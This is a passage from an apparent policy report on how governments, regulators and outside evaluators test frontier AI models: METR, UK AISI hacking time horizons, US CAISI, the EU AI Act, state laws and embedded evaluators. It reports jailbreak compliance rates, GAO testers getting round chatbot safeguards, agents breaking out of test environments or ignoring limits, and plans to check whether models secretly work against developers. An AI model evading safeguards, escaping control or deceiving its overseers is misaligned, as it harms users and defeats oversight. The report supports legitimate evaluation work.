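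The danger of helping competitors is also a weaker reason to withhold the full report from a government than from the public. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it. They would have to keep it secure and would need technical help to interpret it.

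McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could specify the earlier rate Anthropic uses as its baseline and whether AI has to cause all of the doubling or only most of it. To let outsiders check the 80% estimate, Anthropic would have to publish more of the evidence than it allowed METR to publish.

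## Government testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Governments can also test models themselves, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. In 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each created an institute to do this. Public money pays for the testing, and the testers can work with security agencies that know which threats matter most. The institutes still need a developer's agreement to test a model before its release, because neither national government requires such testing. The British institute publishes detailed measurements of how quickly AI is improving at hacking, while the American one stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

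### The UK AI Security Institute

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the AI Security Institute (AISI), which published it, as a government organisation whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. Its work covers subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology.

AISI's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026. AISI's budget is therefore roughly $80 million, compared with the $15 million or so that METR sought for its main work in 2026. AISI also helps testers outside government. In June 2026 it released part of its evaluation software for anyone to use, along with a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when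 a user asks.

The institute is close to policymakers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the trends report, she called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the pace of frontier AI. Whittlestone and Clark recommended such closeness, but it also means that someone who helps run the measurements advises on policies that the results might support or undermine.

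Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, happens by agreement with the developer in Britain. No law gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) a right to see a model, so the developer decides whether to provide one, which version and when. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing in fields such as biology and keep the government's goodwill. Some also work with AISI on research. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a research agreement with the institute.

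AISI's test results apply only to the version of a model that it receives. The institute examined one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which did better. If a developer keeps improving a model after outsiders have tested it, the test results may understate what the released version can do.

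### How fast AI is improving at hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking with a time horizon, much as METR does for software work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains the method. Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

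AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which gives the yearly figures in the table.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
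| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026, with any one model left out | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 5.3 to 7.6 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the November rate and about 94 minutes at the February rate. An official who had planned around the November rate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February rate.

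The change may be partly due to the choice of period. The February estimate covers only the time since late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared. AISI gives no starting date for the November estimate, and in METR's figures a later start can shorten the doubling time considerably. But the February estimate does not depend on any single model, and it is close to the rate that AISI calculates from METR's separate tasks.

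AISI made the February estimate internally and published it three months later. By then it was out of date, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI could not say precisely how far above the trends Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were because, like METR, it had run out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

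At the February rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months after it released Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, but the tasks clearly became too easy much sooner than the trend implied. Even with about $80 million a year, AISI has as much trouble as the nonprofits in keeping its tests hard enough.

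The limit that AISI removed for GPT-5.5 was 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon, and because a fixed limit makes models from different years easier to compare. As a result, the published horizons understate what the models can do, much as Astra's score with the Standard harness did.

AISI's "cyber ranges", which simulate small company networks, come closer to showing a model's full ability. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to carry out a long attack. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as in the shorter tasks, and thinks models would probably do better with even more. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first range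 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the first range could easily be luck. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

AISI shares its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on how to protect themselves. The measurements therefore have a practical use, even though AISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

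### The American centre and its evaluation of DeepSeek

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden established within NIST, the government's measurement agency, through an executive order in 2023. In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

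According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. It would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the centre's duties, which focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The duties also include comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and assessing the state of international competition.

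The Department of Commerce also wanted the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards. This duty had little to do with measurement, and it meant that the body testing American models also had to defend their makers' interests abroad. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the old institute had at least set out to work with universities and civil society, while the new one put industry first and was likely to neglect problems such as discrimination.

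The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its official page still calls it industry's main point of contact within the government for testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since Biden's presidency. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the White House told the centre to take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order. Removing the announcement makes it harder for outsiders to know which companies have accepted testing, though it doesn't by itself cancel any agreement.

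Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of foreign AI systems, and in autumn 2025 the centre published one of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

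NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives some of the figures. When testers used jailbreaking prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its task. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Use of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

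### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave security agencies a larger part in testing. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the policy change to models such as Mythos, which can find and exploit serious software faults by themselves. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require licences for new models.

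The order gave the Treasury, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. It determines which models the arrangement covers, and the director of the NSA makes the final decision. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, so 30 days is enough to run existing tests but probably too short to build and check new ones when a model does something unexpected.

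Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. The centre continued to evaluate models for the government. OpenAI wanted the White House to strengthen the centre. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do work that the centre was already doing.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Officials did not disclose the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). They also would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Companies may have known more than the public, because CBS News' *Trump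 administration finalizes AI framework, official says* mentions a White House meeting with industry to discuss the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Meanwhile, the centre lost two directors. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher took over as director, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still wasn't publishing and that, according to two anonymous former officials, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will let the White House alter or suppress findings that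 the technology industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

The centre could use the money. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, so testers have to examine every step, which is slow. A well-funded public institute would be a natural place to develop the methods.

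In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents. Its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force isn't a research laboratory, so it will depend on others for technical evidence.

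### Choice of tests, access, publication and refusal

AISI chooses its own tests and explains its choices, including those that lower the scores, such as the token limit. In the United States, CAISI's duties cover unclassified evaluations, while the June order assigns hacking tests largely to security agencies. The NSA probably knows more than any civilian body about how real attacks work, so its involvement should make the tests more realistic. But the new benchmark covers only hacking. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

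To measure dangerous abilities, testers need a model that will attempt the task. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to attack a simulated network, and its low score would then reflect the refusal rather than a lack of skill. DeepSeek publishes the trained weights of its models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them and remove their safeguards. Most leading American models run only on their developers' servers, so a government needs the company's help to test them without safeguards. AISI's report on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gives the token limits and success rates but not the state of the models' safeguards, so readers cannot judge whether the results are too low. The American framework may settle this point for participating companies, but outsiders cannot check while it remains secret.

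The two countries differ much more clearly in what they publish. There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it could help attackers and cause contamination. AISI shows that a government can withhold the tasks and still publish useful results. Its May report gives doubling times, success rates and the weaknesses of the method without describing how to carry out an attack. British publication isn't automatic either, as the three-month delay to the February estimate shows. But outside researchers can at least dispute AISI's figures, while they have had no new American assessments to dispute since June.

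A government can test released products without asking their developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four public chatbots without telling the developers. Its testers met refusals but got round the safeguards of all four. Such tests show what an ordinary customer could obtain, which matters for public safety, but they don't cover unreleased models.

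Neither government can legally penalize a developer under these arrangements for refusing to provide an unreleased model. In the United States, however, Mondaq suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage may make the framework close to compulsory in practice. Developers that take part can also choose, together with the government, which partners get early access to a model. AISI has less power over the leading developers, most of which are American, and relies more on being useful to them.

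Informal pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty because a company can't know in advance what will satisfy the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warning that the choice of partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The article notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A company in that position may cooperate with testers out of fear, or it may hide problems that it expects the government to use against it.

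### Whether national interests bias the results

One objection to government testing is that governments have their own interests, such as promoting national companies. The DeepSeek evaluation is a good test of this objection because all the headline comparisons favoured the American side. When the evaluation was released, Lutnick called relying on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

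The choice of questions looks one-sided. Price and adoption matter for trade but have little to do with security. The centre also counted how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, a measure on which a Chinese model was likely to do worse. An even-handed test of political influence would also have checked whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

The security results are harder to dismiss. A gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from small choices in the test, though its size may depend on which jailbreaks the centre used. Researchers in any country can also repeat the comparison, since DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss are free to download and the other American models are available to customers. The evaluation's bias seems to lie mainly in what the centre chose to measure and how officials presented the results, and readers can correct for that.

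Britain also has an economic interest in AI. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the government hopes that AI will bring growth. AISI also needs American companies to keep sending it models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It has still reported dangerous abilities in American models, and these were its most striking findings of 2026. But such findings can also benefit developers, because a government warning that a model is exceptionally capable can serve as an advertisement.

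One reply to the objection is that governments suffer if their measurements are wrong. A government that underrates a national company's model may leave its own hospitals and banks unprepared for attacks, so it also has a national interest in accuracy. A second reply is that countries have different interests, so they are less likely to make the same errors. The British and American institutes have worked together, according to NIST, and both belong to the international network of government institutes. If two governments tested the same model separately and published their results, a bias in one would be easier to see. This safeguard has weakened since the American centre stopped publishing.

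The replies also assume that a government wants to find out about the dangers. That is more likely if the people who measure AI don't also have the job of promoting it. The Super Intelligence Force has to both assess the risks of AI and keep the United States ahead. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), its head, Clayton, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would better enable the country to deal with the dangers. A task force led by someone who already holds that view has little reason to look for evidence that moving more slowly would be safer.

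## The EU AI Act and American state laws: who must measure and who may check

British and American officials need a developer's agreement to test a model before its release. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more power over models on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to them and fine developers that refuse. The EU's AI Act still leaves most of the measuring to developers, but it requires them to meet a legal standard and show officials the results. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models rely more on what developers publish and report about themselves.

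### What developers have to test and report

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The article doesn't require anyone outside the company to run the tests.

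The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its chapter on safety and security. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers that don't sign have to meet the same obligations in another way.

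The Code addresses several problems that make company scores hard to trust. Developers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model would, so they can't rely on a low score from a weak test. They must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and give officials at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one, with more on request. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

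The developer must put all this in a Model Report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the day the model goes on sale. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable. The office receives the full text, except for anything the developer must remove under national security laws. That exception could matter when security agencies have secretly tested an American company's models.

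The public sees much less, because developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A European official could therefore read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, while outside researchers could not.

### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

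Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves, but the Code allows two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, while a model that greatly extends what AI can do should not. The earlier model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

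This exception depends on scores the developer produces itself. A low reasoning setting greatly reduced Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so a developer that tested its new model at such a setting could wrongly conclude that the model was no more capable than the old one. The Code tries to prevent this by applying its general testing standards to these benchmarks and requiring a safety margin for measurement errors. But the developer still makes the initial judgment, and officials see its reasons only in the Model Report.

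The second exception applies when a developer searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no one can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators need secure systems, expertise in the particular risk and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. If few groups meet these conditions and several companies plan releases at the same time, a developer could fail to find one despite an honest search.

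The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer. It requires the developer to give the evaluator access, information, time and other resources, but doesn't say who should pay the evaluator's fee. This leaves some doubt about whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one company would count as independent.

The rules for models already on the market are more generous to outsiders. Unless the first exception applies, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public version, including any private reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers choose these evaluators using published criteria. They can't retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business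 days. METR had no such guarantee at Anthropic, but it was studying internal records and unreleased models, which this part of the Code doesn't cover.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

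The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies how far this access can go. Officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed. If necessary, they can make the developer switch off logging of their activity so that the company can't learn the test questions.

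Anthropic was free to turn down METR's requests, but a developer that refuses access the Commission has lawfully demanded risks a fine, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. A developer also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

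The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them, which is useful because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies. A developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so a thorough evaluation might never become public.

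In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

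In September, a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments or ignored limits. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission was building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements alone. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but gave no details.

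Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders urging the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

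Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser. Mätzler describes his job as supporting the testing and evaluation of models. A panel can advise on what to test and warn of dangers, but extended testing also needs engineers, computing power and secure facilities. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which is much better established, ran out of difficult hacking tasks.

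### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also makes developers produce the evidence. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

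SB 53 is unusual in explicitly covering models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state can learn about a danger before the public does. However, SB 53 doesn't give the office a right to test the model.

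Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the signing, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. She also announced that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them and publish annual reports.

There is also interest in California in making outside audits mandatory, but CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

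The federal government could weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides it (pre-emption).

The table compares the EU rules with the two state laws as their governors signed or announced them in 2025.

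| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Developer | Developer |
| Who checks | AI Office, which can test the model or appoint experts | Attorney general can enforce the law in court | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue |
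| Who pays | Developer for its own tests, Commission for the experts it appoints | Developer for its own tests | Developer for its own tests |
| What officials receive | Nearly complete Model Report and incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use and incident reports | Incident reports |
| What the public sees | Summary, where necessary for managing risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety protocols and the office's annual reports |
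| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

### Reporting a rise in research automation

Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of the developer's research. The developer plans to release that model on 1 September. Its best public model has been on sale, unchanged, since 1 January.

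It isn't entirely clear whether the AI Act covers the new model in March. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model can also count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. This doesn't apply to models used for purely internal processes, unless they have systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts models as being on the market if they are used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

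A developer might therefore already have obligations if its staff used the new model every day to maintain a commercial service. A developer that used it only to design the next model could argue that this was research, and an American company could also argue that the work took place outside the EU.

The developer should already have notified the Commission that it was developing one of the most advanced models. Officials would then know the model existed, but not necessarily that it was speeding up research.

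If the developer had signed the Code, the AI Office could learn the news in three other ways before or at release. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer must review its safety framework if it expects that a major change in how it develops models will make the risks unacceptable. Once it approved a revised framework, it would have five business days to send it to the AI Office. But a developer that thought the risks were still acceptable, as Anthropic did in August, might see no need for a special review.

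The second route is the report on the developer's existing public model. Developers update the reports on their most capable public models every six months, in this case by 1 July. The update has to describe how the developer plans to use AI to improve the model and how more advanced models may differ. But no six-monthly update is due if the public model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, so the developer could avoid this deadline by not changing that model, even while its internal models were advancing quickly.

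The Model Report on the new model would be due by 1 September, or about 22 September if the AI Office allowed the extra 15 business days. It would have to describe the model's use in developing other models, but the Code doesn't require an acceleration factor or any other specific measure of research automation. The AI Office could therefore learn of the finding only six months after the developer made it.

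California might hear sooner. If the developer followed the three-month schedule and had sent its last summary on 1 March, the next would be due around 1 June. But the summary has to cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make weapons or escaping the developer's control. Faster research doesn't by itself meet that definition, so a developer that assessed the catastrophic risk and found it small could report that without saying how much faster its research had become.

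In New York, the finding alone would not trigger the 72-hour rule, because it isn't a safety incident. The deadlines would be much shorter if the model caused harm. Under the EU Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California generally allows 15 days for the incidents its law covers, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. All three therefore require faster reporting of incidents than of trends, though learning of a trend could give officials more time to prepare.

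### Whether officials need tests of their own

There are good reasons to make developers produce most of the evidence. They can test a model during training, they know how to get the best performance from it, and they pay for the work themselves, so taxpayers don't have to. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. If each took 20 business days to evaluate, one team assessing them in turn would need about 16 weeks per model. A regulator that repeated these evaluations for every company would need a large staff and would delay releases.

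A regulator that only reads reports, however, may not notice when a test was poor. The random samples can reveal some faults. If a tenth of the runs went wrong, for instance because a tool broke, five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one bad run, and fifty would have more than a 99% chance. Since the AI Office can ask for more samples, it could find many such faults without running the model.

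Samples are much less useful for detecting weak elicitation. A transcript shows that a model failed a task, but not whether it would have succeeded with a better harness. For example, nobody could have worked out from failed attempts alone how much OpenAI would raise its score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. An official would need to know which settings to try and have enough access to try them.

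METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports also suggests that full documents aren't enough. The AI Office should get documents about as complete as the private report that METR read in August. But METR accepted the February report's conclusion largely because of its own tests. An official without such tests would have had to either accept the conclusion on weak evidence or reject it even though it was probably right.

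The AI Office could avoid this problem by rerunning only the evaluations that a release decision depends on, especially when a developer says its model is just below a danger threshold. Companies would also have more reason to test carefully if they didn't know which results officials would check.

But the AI Office needs some expertise to use even this power well. Under Article 92, it can test a model for compliance only if the developer's information is insufficient, so its staff must first recognise that something is missing. It can investigate systemic risks without meeting that condition, but someone must still suspect a danger that the developer's own report may have understated.

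## Outside evaluators: who appoints them, pays them and lets them publish

A regulator that can't test models itself has to rely on someone who can. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see far more than a customer can. But each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them. Research on pollution audits and drug trials suggests that such terms can greatly affect what an outside checker reports.

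### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's main commitment, that each frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, with the evaluators verifying that each kept its word. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

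Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators the same kind of access.

On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump unveiled. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Having a firm visit once a year to read documents could arguably satisfy that wording, but it would fall well short of what Amodei and Altman had promised.

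### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the details were "still being worked out". A month later, Anthropic still described the partnership as at an early stage.

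METR's arrangement was further along. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worried that details of the architecture might leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

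OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

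OpenAI's programme gives evaluators much less access than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also admitted in a footnote that METR's work would have a narrower scope than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

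| Evaluator | Scope and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
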